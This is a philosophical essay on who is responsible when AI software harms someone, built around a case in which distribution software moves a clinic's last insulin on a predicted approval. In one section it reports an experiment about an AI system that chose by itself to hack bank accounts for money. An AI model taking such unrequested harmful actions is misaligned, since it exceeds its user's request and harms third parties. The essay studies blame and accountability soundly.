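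Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) comes closer to contradicting the usual view. List compares AI systems with organisations such as companies, which can have aims and make decisions as a whole. He holds that an organisation can be responsible if it can make moral judgments, has access to the relevant information and controls what it does. In principle, an AI system could meet the same conditions. But a predictor is an especially poor candidate, because its developer designed it to estimate someone else's approval, not to judge whether a transfer is right. List's comparison may matter more for the distributor. If a company can be responsible as a whole, the fact that its knowledge was scattered among its employees may not excuse it.

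Other writers set aside the question of what AI systems are. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed criteria for making machines responsible in a purely legal sense, to avoid debates about whether they have minds. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical reasons. A society could give an AI system some of these without the rest, for example by letting people sue it without letting it vote. The paper's model is maritime law. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or halt its software.

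Letting the patient sue the software could be useful when nobody can find an owner, but here the patient knows who the distributor is, and the distributor knows who made the software. The software has no money of its own for a court to seize, and allowing the suit might make it easier for the two companies to avoid his claim.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can open gaps in four kinds of responsibility, and that some of these gaps also arise without machines that learn.

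| Gap | What is missing | In the insulin case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who did wrong and has no excuse | Everyone can say that they could not have foreseen this transfer |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for what happened | The manager can explain why she kept the threshold, but not why the clinic lost its insulin |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to citizens | If the distributor were a public health service, a private company would have shaped its decisions out of public view |
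| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The developer relies on the overseer to prevent bad transfers, and she relies on the software to ask |

Gaps in culpability are older than AI, since large companies and bureaucracies also do harm for which no individual is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about these gaps because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

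The gap in moral accountability takes an unusual form when software acts on a prediction. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this gap partly to opaque programs, as when a doctor cannot explain how an AI system reached a diagnosis. A more transparent program would help that doctor, because the feature of the scan that led to the diagnosis may also be a reason to believe it. It would help the insulin patient much less. Suppose the developer could fully explain the 94% by showing that the manager nearly always approved requests from the hospital and seldom refused to move twelve vials or fewer. This would explain why the software predicted a yes, but it would not give a reason for leaving the clinic without insulin.

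### Denying the gap

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, believe that responsibility gaps exist, and they describe two ways other writers deny this. One is to appeal to an accepted standard. If a buyer accepts batches in which 2.5% of the goods are defective, perhaps no one does wrong when a diagnostic program that is right 97.5% of the time misses a tumour. The distributor cannot easily use this argument. The 6% in the insulin case estimates how often the manager would disagree, and some transfers she would refuse are harmless, while some she would approve are dangerous. To appeal to a standard, the distributor would have to measure how often its transfers hurt patients.

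The other way is to trace the harm back to a person who chose to rely on the machine. Lang and colleagues cite Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that whoever delegates a task to an AI system remains responsible for the result. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a program with a better record, and the patient dies. This death is fairly easy to trace to his decision, because he saw the case and chose to defer. If the insulin threshold was a default that the manager never saw, she delegated nothing, and the harm traces back to the people who set the default or installed the software.

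Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that the gap disappears once we recognise the many ways of holding someone or something responsible. Where blame is out of place, it may still make sense to demand an explanation or to restrict what a machine may do. Peter Königs doubts that a gap would be much of a problem. John Danaher had warned that if people want to punish someone for a death and there is nobody to punish, they may lose trust in the law. As Gogoshin reports, Königs replied that courts can also impose sanctions to prevent future harm, and that these can satisfy the public's desire for justice. Gogoshin accepts that gaps exist where people use AI, but denies that AI itself produces them or makes matters worse, arguing that the practice of blaming and punishing people was already deeply flawed.

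List takes the opposite view. According to Lang and colleagues, he thinks society should tolerate new kinds of AI only if it can fill any responsibility gaps they create. Lang and colleagues largely follow him and propose that doctors, hospitals and software companies fill the gaps by volunteering to share responsibility for harms that none of them is to blame for.

The case for tolerating gaps is stronger for punishment than for explanation. The handbook chapter points out that a programmer can often prevent a repeat without anyone being punished, and that a funeral can affirm a soldier's worth even if nobody is responsible for his death. But repairing the system or holding a ceremony would not explain to the insulin patient why his clinic had run out.

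### Answering without fault

Kiener argues that someone owes the patient an explanation even in the version of the case where nobody was at fault. As in the lorry driver's case, a person owes one if she caused, or merely contributed to, a harm she had a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this *strict* answerability because, like strict liability, it does not require fault. Kiener first defended the idea in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024).

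His argument builds on a point made by the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach but cannot go today, the reason does not disappear. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Applied to the lorry driver, the argument is roughly this:

1. If someone does not achieve what she had reason to achieve, she has reason to do the next best thing.
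2. The driver had a duty to guard against hitting people. He took every precaution, but he hit a child, so his precautions did not achieve their purpose.
3. He therefore has reason to do the next best thing.
4. If he treated the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show the parents disrespect and hurt them further.
5. He avoids this by acknowledging his part and answering to them.
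6. So he owes them an answer, although he was not at fault.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. Its weakest step concerns the precautions. Gardner was discussing people who do not do what they have reason to do, but the driver did everything that anyone could reasonably expect, so Kiener has to count the bad outcome itself as a kind of shortfall. A critic could say that the driver should treat the parents with compassion, as any passer-by should, but does not owe them an answer. Kiener's best evidence against this is that even if the parents already knew exactly what had happened and that the driver had been careful, they would still be entitled to hear it from him, though not from a passer-by.

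Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable for what she did only if she was able to respond to the reasons against it and had the opportunity to do so in that situation. If the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such opportunity. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) repeat Kiener's reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but he points out that it can come earlier, when the person can still take precautions against harm of that type. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against the harm, because those reasons are why one takes them. So anyone with a duty to guard against a type of harm had an opportunity to respond, even if she could not foresee the particular case.

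Shoemaker could answer that this makes her answerable for her precautions, not for the harm. If she could show that they were faultless, there would be nothing more to discuss. The difference would matter little to the patient, who mainly wants to know what precautions people took. It would matter more if he also wanted someone to acknowledge a connection with what happened to him, which Kiener's account requires.

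Baum and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that act without approval at each step. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles her correspondence. Each meeting refusal makes sense on its own, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who want supervision. She cannot check every message without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can take precautions when she sets its instructions, reviews what it has done and revises the instructions. If a student complains, she has to explain whether the instructions were adequate, and she cannot excuse herself by saying she never saw the request.

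Similarly, the meeting took away only the dispatch manager's last opportunity to stop the transfer. She may have had an earlier one if she was able to change the threshold. The developer had one when it designed the software, and the distributor had one when it decided how to use the software. If the clinic lost its spare box to a broken refrigerator and all three had taken every reasonable precaution, they would still owe the patient an answer, though it could be short.

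Kiener also holds that someone is not answerable for a harm that she would have caused if something else had not caused it first. His example is an engineer whose faulty backup system would have made a car speed up if the owner's settings had not already done so. A manager who would have approved the transfer, but whom the software bypassed, is in a similar position. Her hypothetical approval caused nothing, so on his account she is answerable only if something she actually did contributed to the harm, such as keeping the threshold at 90%.

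Her 400 past decisions contributed too, because the predictor learned from them. Kiener says that even a very small contribution is enough when the person had a duty to guard against the harm. This seems harsh if nobody told her that the software would use her decisions to act without her, though she could give that as her answer.

### More people than the patient can ask

If everyone who contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against it is answerable, many people will usually be answerable for a harm involving an AI system. For a self-driving car, Kiener lists engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and users. He concludes that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. Each person is answerable for the whole harm, however many others are too. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may be right to ask her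 first.

Kiener admits that having many answerable people creates a dilemma. The patient cannot question everyone, but singling out one person would be arbitrary and unfair. The declarations of responsibility that Kiener defends therefore have a further use. Someone who volunteers to answer was already answerable, and by volunteering she allows the patient to turn to her without treating her unfairly. Baum and colleagues describe the remaining problem as deciding in what order people should answer, and they think it is tractable.

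They may be too optimistic about cases where two companies can each blame the other. The manager could tell the patient why she kept the threshold, the distributor why it bought the software, and the developer why it chose 90%. The patient might hear all of this and still not learn why it seemed acceptable to leave his clinic without insulin. Nobody had considered that question, and anyone answering him honestly would have to admit it.

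### Blame and compensation

Demanding an answer can help the patient find out whom they may blame, which strict answerability alone does not settle. Baum and colleagues describe what might happen next. The head of the research group might justify the refusals by showing that her other commitments were more urgent. Or she might admit that her instructions were inadequate but show that she could not reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she may be to blame. If her instructions were good and the software did not follow them, the company that provides it has to answer.

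Kiener goes further and suggests that if people reliably answered to one another, it is unclear why anyone would still need blame, although he accepts that an inquiry may reveal faults that deserve blame. This is hard to accept where someone left out a cheap precaution. Suppose the developer knew that its software would sometimes empty a clinic's refrigerator, and did nothing because apologising was cheaper than fixing the software. If the developer explained this to the patient, the patient would have a reason to blame it. A company that only had to explain itself would also have less reason to be careful.

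Answerability does not determine who pays either. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, a person who is strictly answerable can avoid both blame and a duty to compensate by showing that she took care. In the case of the broken refrigerator, the patient might therefore receive three honest explanations but no money. Baum and colleagues say only that their account identifies parties he could bring a claim against. A legislature could make one of the companies pay regardless of fault, or it could spread the cost through taxes or insurance, which Matthias says societies already use to deal with accidents that are nobody's fault.

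## Whether the overseer can be blamed for a decision she never made

The distributor might say that if the prediction was right, the dispatch manager would have sent the insulin herself had she not been in a meeting. On this view, she is as much to blame for the patient's stay in hospital as if she had clicked "approve". Several philosophers have defended reasoning of this kind, though it seems odd to blame someone for a decision she did not make.

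### Blame for what someone would have done

In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel observed that someone who would behave like a coward in danger may never face danger, and that "his moral record will be different" as a result. A standard example is a person who would have collaborated with the Nazis but emigrated on business before they took power. Philosophers call this *circumstantial luck*, or luck in the choices and opportunities a person faces.

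Michael Zimmerman argued in 2002 that such luck cannot change how blameworthy anyone is. *Moral Luck Defended* (Hanna 2012) recounts his example of two assassins. George shoots his target, while Georg is just as ready to shoot but has his view blocked by a truck. Zimmerman accepts that only George is responsible for a death, but holds that the two are equally blameworthy because Georg would freely have fired if he had had a clear shot. Since there is no killing to blame Georg for, Zimmerman calls him blameworthy "tout court", for what he would have done.

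To apply this to the insulin, suppose that a manager at another depot has the same character and the same record. She is at her desk when the software asks about an identical transfer. She sees that it would empty a clinic's refrigerator and carelessly approves it. The argument then runs:

1. The manager at her desk is to blame for approving the transfer.
2. The manager in the meeting would freely have done the same if the software had asked her.
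3. The two differ only in when their meetings took place, which neither of them controlled.
4. If two people differ only in factors beyond their control, they are equally blameworthy.
5. So the manager in the meeting is as blameworthy as the manager at her desk.

Most people would resist the conclusion. David Enoch and the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, who side with Zimmerman, say this is because it is usually hard to know what someone would have done. That makes the argument more pressing here, because a good predictor supplies some of the missing knowledge. The situation in which the manager would have approved is also very close to what happened, since her meeting could easily have been an hour later.

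Even if Zimmerman is right, the distributor gains little. On his view the manager is blameworthy to a certain degree, but she is not responsible for the transfer, just as Georg is not responsible for a death. She would be just as blameworthy if the software had crashed and the insulin had stayed in the village. Every other manager in the country who would have approved such a transfer is equally blameworthy. The patient therefore still can't tell whom to blame for what happened to him, because the argument applies equally to people who had no connection to it.

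The argument also works only if she would have been at fault for approving, which a correct prediction of her approval does not establish. If she would have typed a quick "yes" from the meeting because nobody had told her that the clinic had no other insulin, her ignorance might have excused her even if she had actually typed it.

Step 4 is also open to doubt. Its defenders mainly argue that it seems unfair to blame the collaborator more than the emigrant when only luck separates them. Hanna replies that judging everyone by what they freely did applies the same standard to all. Nor does anyone have to give people equal opportunities to behave well or badly. If one person happens to walk past a drowning baby and another never does, the second has no grounds for complaint.

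### Whether there is a fact about her decision

Step 2 assumes that there is a definite answer to what the manager would have decided. There may be none if an overseer has no settled view of such cases. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, describes a more general difficulty for anyone who thinks that earlier events do not determine free choices. On David Lewis's influential account, "if the software had asked her, she would have approved" is true only if, among the possible situations in which it asks her, she approves in all those most like the real one. If her choice is free in this sense, she refuses in some of those situations, even though everything before her choice is the same as in those where she approves. Both that statement and "she would have refused" are therefore false.

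Some philosophers revise Lewis's account to avoid this result. Others hold that a choice can be free even if earlier events determine it, in which case there can be a fact about what she would have chosen. But Hartman points out that those earlier events are beyond her control. Someone who accepts that she can be blameworthy for a choice those events determined has already accepted that luck can affect blame, which Zimmerman set out to deny.

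Zimmerman falls back on probabilities. If there was a 99% probability that Georg would have fired, Zimmerman thinks we could conclude either that Georg has 99% of George's responsibility or that there is a 99% probability that the two are equally responsible. He leans towards the second. For the manager, the figure would be 94%.

Hanna answers that "she would probably have approved" can mean two things. It may mean that there is a fact about whether she would have approved, and that she probably would have. That doesn't help if the worry was that no such fact exists. Or it may mean only that she would have had a strong tendency to approve. But then she might have refused, so luck is no longer the only difference between her and the manager who did approve.

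Hanna also imagines that Georg gets his clear shot and decides not to fire. It is still true that he would probably have fired, yet it would be absurd to call him 99% as guilty as a murderer. It would be almost as strange to say that he was 99% guilty until he absolved himself by not firing. Similarly, a manager who refuses a transfer that the software gave a 94% chance of approval is not 94% to blame for approving it.

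### What a decision adds to a record

People can choose differently from how they have chosen before, sometimes because they know their own record. Hanna's example is Jimmy, who has promised his spouse that he will stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. Jimmy would break his promise in some circumstances, but he seems less culpable than someone who did break it, because he recognised his weakness and acted on his reasons not to give in to it.

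Suppose a manager notices that she approves almost anything when a message interrupts her in a meeting, so she has a deputy handle requests during meetings. A predictor trained on her record would correctly estimate that she would approve a request if interrupted. Blaming her for that predicted approval would ignore the sensible precaution she took against it.

The dispatch manager in the insulin case made no such arrangement, but she also differs from Georg, who had a rifle and a plan that he failed to carry out because of luck. Hanna suspects that much of our unease about letting Georg off comes from that plan. The manager did not intend to empty a clinic's refrigerator.

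Hartman argues that blame for a merely hypothetical choice has nothing to respond to. In one example, Charles enjoys gambling but is never reckless. He would gamble away his family's savings if he lost his job, but he hasn't lost it, and he thinks such gambling is wrong. His wife, Jan, somehow knows what he would do and resents him for it. Hartman says that people who blame someone are protesting against the attitude implicit in what that person did. Charles has done and intended nothing that expresses contempt for his family's security, so he has nothing to repent of or put right in response to Jan's resentment.

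Charles's weakness is real, and Jan could reasonably worry about it. The distributor could likewise worry about a manager whose predicted answers are careless, and might train her or take her off certain decisions. But suppose it ran 50 dangerous transfers through the predictor and reprimanded every manager whose predicted answer was yes. The managers would rightly protest that they had not approved anything. It is hard to see why a reprimand would become fair once the software carried out one of those transfers without asking the manager.

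### The actual sequence of events

Harry Frankfurt's work on free will supports a similar conclusion. Most philosophers had assumed that a person is responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argued against this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is excellent at judging what Jones is about to decide. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will make him do it, for example with a potion or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never has to act. Jones could not have avoided doing what Black wanted, yet he seems fully responsible, since Black played no part in what happened. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place.

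Like Black, the insulin software predicts what someone would decide, but it acted while the manager sat in a meeting, whereas Black stood by and let Jones decide. If responsibility depends on what actually led to an act, as Frankfurt thought, the decision the manager would have made is irrelevant to her responsibility, just as the potion Black never used is irrelevant to Jones's.

Another of Frankfurt's cases is even closer to the manager's. A different Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He panics, forgets his decision and acts purely out of fear. Frankfurt says that this man may be fully responsible for having made the decision, which may also reflect on his character. But because the decision played no role in producing the act, Frankfurt thinks it would be "gratuitous" to give it a role in judging the act. The manager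 has an even stronger defense, because she never made a decision.

The software moved the insulin because it predicted that the overseer would approve, and it would have done the same if that prediction had been wrong. The prediction came from her 400 past decisions and took effect because of the threshold, and she had a part in both. The distributor could argue that her judgment played a role in the transfer, but anyone connecting her to it has to rely on those past decisions and the threshold, rather than on an approval she never gave.

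Frankfurt's argument remains controversial. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the older view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad one. The manager's case does not depend on this dispute. The older view also excuses her for what happened during the meeting, because she could not have stopped a transfer she did not know about.

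### Blame before the act

Acting on a predicted choice may also bring to mind *prepunishment*, which is punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed. Christopher New argued in 1992 that this might be permissible. Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* gives a version of New's example. Ben, a sheriff, knows that Algy will break the speed limit on a remote road tomorrow and that it will be impossible to punish him afterwards, so he locks Algy up for the night. Ben releases him the next morning, and Algy speeds as expected.

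Saul Smilansky objected in 1994 that this punishes an innocent man. Until Algy speeds, he can still choose not to, and Smilansky argued that respect for him requires leaving this "window of moral opportunity" open. New replied that if Ben really knows what Algy will do, waiting would be an empty gesture. Kaiserman agrees with New in principle but doubts that the conditions for permissible prepunishment will often arise.

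But New's defence does not extend to the manager, because it depends on a crime that will in fact take place. Kaiserman says that if it is not yet true that Algy will speed, there is nothing to punish him for, and that detaining someone to prevent a crime is not punishment. He adds that a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission may deserve honours before he leaves, but that if he backs out, many people would feel he never deserved them. What a person deserves may depend on what she does later. But the manager has not made a decision about this transfer and never will, because the insulin has gone by the time she leaves the meeting.

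Smilansky's objection applies even more strongly to the manager than to Algy, because Algy still gets a chance to drive slowly, while the software took away her chance to refuse. Blaming her for the predicted approval would treat her as if she could have refused and chose not to.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

If she is to blame for anything, it must be for something she did before or after the meeting. Philosophers call it *tracing* when they explain a person's responsibility at one time by a choice she made earlier. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009) gives the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are too poor to avoid the accident, but he is still responsible because he could have chosen not to get drunk and should have known what might follow.

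Tracing therefore requires control over the earlier choice and some ability to foresee where it would lead. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argued that people often seem responsible for results they could not have foreseen when they made the earlier choice. His best-known example is Jeff, who at 15 notices that rude boys seem to do better with girls and trains himself to be like them. As a middle-aged manager, he lays off long-serving employees cruelly, without thinking about it. Even if he can no longer help being rude, he still seems blameworthy, yet at 15 he could not have foreseen the layoffs. Vargas concluded that we must give up tracing, rethink what a person has to know to be responsible, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

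Fischer and Tognazzini reply that this requires too much foresight. They argue that Jeff only had to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, not that he would lay off these employees, or any employees. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, disputes whether redescribing the outcome this way solves the whole problem.

Whether the manager could have foreseen the transfer depends on how it is described. Like the software company, she could not have foreseen this particular transfer when she left the threshold at 90%, but she could have foreseen that the software would make some transfers she would have refused. Most of those might involve bandages or a box sent to the wrong shelf, so being able to foresee them does not by itself make her to blame for a patient's hospital stay.

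"Treating some people badly" describes Jeff's case well because it captures what was wrong with the layoffs. The corresponding description here is that the software might take a medicine from people who have no other supply, without requesting approval from anyone. A dispatch manager knows how little stock a village clinic keeps. She could have foreseen this kind of harm if she understood that the threshold was the same for every product, but probably not if the software company had told her that unusual transfers would always come to her.

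Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. Flummer, in *In Defense of Tracing*, reports Matt King's view that negligence or recklessness in the earlier act fully explains the person's responsibility. If so, the manager's fault would lie entirely in keeping a dangerous setting, and a luckier manager who kept the same setting would be just as negligent. Andrew Khoury holds that nobody is responsible for the consequences of their actions. These views differ over whether the patient can blame her for his illness or only for the setting, but on any of them he has to show that she was wrong to keep it.

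### What the manager actually did

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, judges such earlier choices by tracing responsibility to those who delegated a task to the system, including its users and those who designed and approved it. They are to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk, so a manager could think carefully about the danger and still be at fault. The time she saves on routine restocking could justify a few misplaced boxes, but the little more she would save by including last supplies could hardly justify the danger to patients.

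Switching on automatic approval would be the clearest act of delegation, but it need not be a fault, since a reasonable manager might well do it for routine stock. Keeping the threshold is a weaker act of delegation, but she can be more to blame for it. She may have switched the software on during a busy week, when she knew little about it, and then left the threshold alone for months after learning how it worked. How much she is to blame depends on whether she knew what the threshold did and had the power to change it. If she did not know, it depends on whether she ignored an obvious chance to find out.

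Her 400 past decisions are a poor basis for blame, even though the predictor depended on them. Tracing requires an earlier fault, such as Dan's drinking, and there may have been nothing wrong with approving 400 ordinary deliveries. If she approved them carelessly, she may be to blame for that. Tracing the insulin transfer to her carelessness would also require showing that she knew, or should have known, that the software would learn from her answers and act on them. A manager who knows this has another reason to take care, because each hasty "yes" may influence decisions she will never see.

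Whether skipping the log matters depends on what was in it. Suppose that three weeks earlier the software had sent away a clinic's last antibiotics, and a delivery happened to arrive the next morning before anyone needed them. If reviewing the log was part of her job and she had time, she should have found this entry and changed the setting. Her failure to look would be a substantial fault, and the harm that followed was exactly what the review was meant to prevent. If the log showed only routine transfers, reading it would have made no difference. Checking it straight after the meeting could still have helped if there was time to send some of the insulin back.

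The manager might use the correct prediction in her own defence. If she would have approved the transfer anyway, a higher threshold would not have helped the patient. The software would have asked her, she would have said yes, and he would still have gone without insulin. She might therefore argue that her setting did not harm him.

This defence fails for the same reason as the distributor's argument. Frankfurt says that people cannot excuse themselves by citing circumstances that had nothing to do with why they acted. The insulin left the clinic because the software acted on her setting, and the approval she might have given played no part. It would also be strange if she could escape blame for one careless act by pointing out that she would have committed another. She would be equally to blame if the prediction was wrong and she would have refused the transfer, because she still left the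 software free to act without her.

In the insulin case, then, any blame the manager bears is mainly for keeping the threshold. If she knew that the software would act above 90% whatever the product, and could have made it ask about last supplies, she was at fault for not doing so, and the patient can blame her for a kind of harm she should have foreseen. Her fault would be considerably worse if she had ignored an earlier close call in the log. If the 90% threshold was on a settings page that nobody had shown her, and she had no reason to look for it, she may still owe the patient an explanation, but she is not to blame for the transfer.

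## When the absent overseer takes the blame

If nobody showed the dispatch manager the 90% threshold, she is not to blame for the insulin transfer, but people may blame her anyway. The patient's family might ask who at the distributor sent the insulin away, and a clerk would find the manager's name in a column headed "approved by". The clerk would have no reason to suspect that she was in a meeting and never saw the request.

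In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. The metaphor comes from the part of a car's body that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

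### Operators at the controls

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for France in 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without that reading, so control passed to the pilots, without the protections that normally stop them from stalling the aircraft. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but the controls gave neither pilot any sign of what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane tilted so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all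 228 people on board.

French investigators named several causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback the crew received, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the tubes on this model and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems, which causes flying skills to fade.

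Elish traces the focus on pilots partly to American regulations, which make the pilot in command the final authority over an aircraft, and to certification standards, which treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot that meets this standard has therefore not malfunctioned even if it hands over a confusing emergency, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed.

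A scapegoat is someone others choose to blame, usually to protect themselves. Companies may set up a moral crumple zone deliberately, but one can also form unintentionally, because the rules, the design of the controls and the press coverage all draw attention to the operator. For this reason Elish calls it "more than just the articulation of a scapegoat".

Being a moral crumple zone also differs from being fairly blamed for poor supervision, although both can happen to the same person. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's self-driving mode disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking down, possibly at a streamed television show. If she was watching a show, people can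 fairly blame her for that. She is a moral crumple zone to the extent that they also blame her for the software's failure and the disabled brakes. The local police chief said soon after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault.

We can show that people misplace responsibility only if we know how much of it the operator deserves, and Elish does not offer a way to work this out. It is hard to settle how much the pilots of Flight 447 deserve. The dispatch manager's case is easier, because it is a mistake to blame her for approving the transfer rather than for keeping the threshold.

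### A name in the approval record

Elish's operators had a control stick or a brake pedal, and they acted badly or failed to act under conditions that other people had created. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a chatbot's advice and gets the blame when she misses that a medicine it recommends could harm the patient. The dispatch manager had less control over the outcome than any of these people, because she had neither controls to operate nor advice to check.

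The manager's ignorance might protect her from blame. Elish contrasts her main cases with the Therac-25 overdoses, where the technicians' only sign that the radiation machine had malfunctioned was that some patients complained of pain. The press mostly blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians didn't know about the malfunction, and partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The manager knew as little as the technicians did, so people who knew the whole story might excuse her too.

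But someone who reads only the record will see "approved by" and the manager's name, which suggests that she looked at the request and said yes. That reader will probably blame her, as news reports blamed the pilots, for doing the wrong thing at the decisive moment, and will have no reason to ask about thresholds. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers confirm each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. A driver who clicks has at least done something that others can hold against him. Software that predicts an overseer's approval and records it under her name produces the same evidence, even though she confirmed nothing.

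The record could also mislead the manager herself. Like the people in the choice-blindness experiments, she might accept a decision she never made as her own, and apologise for it. An entry stating that the software acted on a 94% estimate without consulting anyone would prevent both mistakes.

Elish's evidence, which consists of accident histories and headlines, shows that operators sometimes take the blame for automated systems, but not how often, or whether an absent overseer would too. Experiments can help answer these questions if one distinguishes how responsible overseers feel from how responsible other people think they are.

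### How responsible overseers feel

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people each oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten 40-second flights. On every flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on the group, participants could choose from all six or from only four, two or one, because an AI system greyed out the rest as unsafe. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

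Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer did not change significantly with the number of actions. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI system did not change either, but the results section includes a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six.

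On the last flight, no available action could have prevented the crash, so participants with six options had no more real control over it than participants with one. They felt more responsible, presumably because they seemed to have had a choice. Feelings of responsibility may therefore depend on apparent control, at least when people cannot tell how much control they had. An overseer who knows that the software bypassed her had no options at all, so she would probably feel even less responsible than the participants with one option. If a record leads her to believe that she made the choice, she may feel as responsible as the participants with six.

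The participants were not trained overseers, and nothing real depended on the drone. Even those who had only one action available were present and had to click. Extending the findings to someone who was never asked is therefore a guess.

A different set of experiments suggests that working with an AI system can make people take more responsibility on themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. They read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank, which paired a person with either an AI or a human teammate. An audit found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not indicate which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more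 for the person and less for the teammate.

In one study, some participants imagined that they were the person in the team, while others judged someone called Jo. Their average answers were:

| | Teammate was an AI system | Teammate was a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Participant judged himself or herself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Participant judged Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Replacing the colleague with an AI system added about ten points to the responsibility people took on themselves and nine to the responsibility they gave Jo. People also held themselves eight to ten points less responsible than they held Jo. This supports treating the two questions separately, because an overseer will probably feel less responsible than observers think she is, even if working with an AI system raises both figures. Another of the studies suggests that participants held the human more responsible partly because they thought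 the AI system had less freedom to decide than a colleague would have had.

The scale ran only from the AI system to the person, so participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank or to the company that built the software. Any responsibility they took away from the AI system had to go to the person. The four studies were also not preregistered, although the effect appeared in all of them.

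### Whom observers blame

People often blame an AI system more than its user when they know the system itself chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI system that took money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI system's at 47.4. When the user had only asked for money and the AI system chose to hack, the user's score fell to 49.7 and the system's rose to 73.7. In a version that included the developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and attributed less of it to the user, but no less to the AI system.

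These findings seem to conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, most likely because the participants had different information. The bank's audit did not establish who had done what, so people tended to hold the human responsible. Participants who read the hacking story knew exactly what each party had contributed. Other differences may matter too, since Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party and described a crime rather than a mistake.

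If this explanation is right, the wording of the approval record could greatly affect how much observers blame the manager. Those who believe she approved the transfer would judge her more like the user who ordered the hacking, while those who know the software chose the transfer without asking her would judge her more like the user who only set a goal. In the hacking story, the two users' blame scores were 37 points apart.

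People still tend to hold the human mainly responsible when she makes the last move. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, described a car crash to 388 people. Participants held the driver 28 points less responsible, on a 200-point scale, when an AI warning system had been active than when it had been off. But they still held the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI system. The manager did not make the last move, although someone reading the record would probably think she did.

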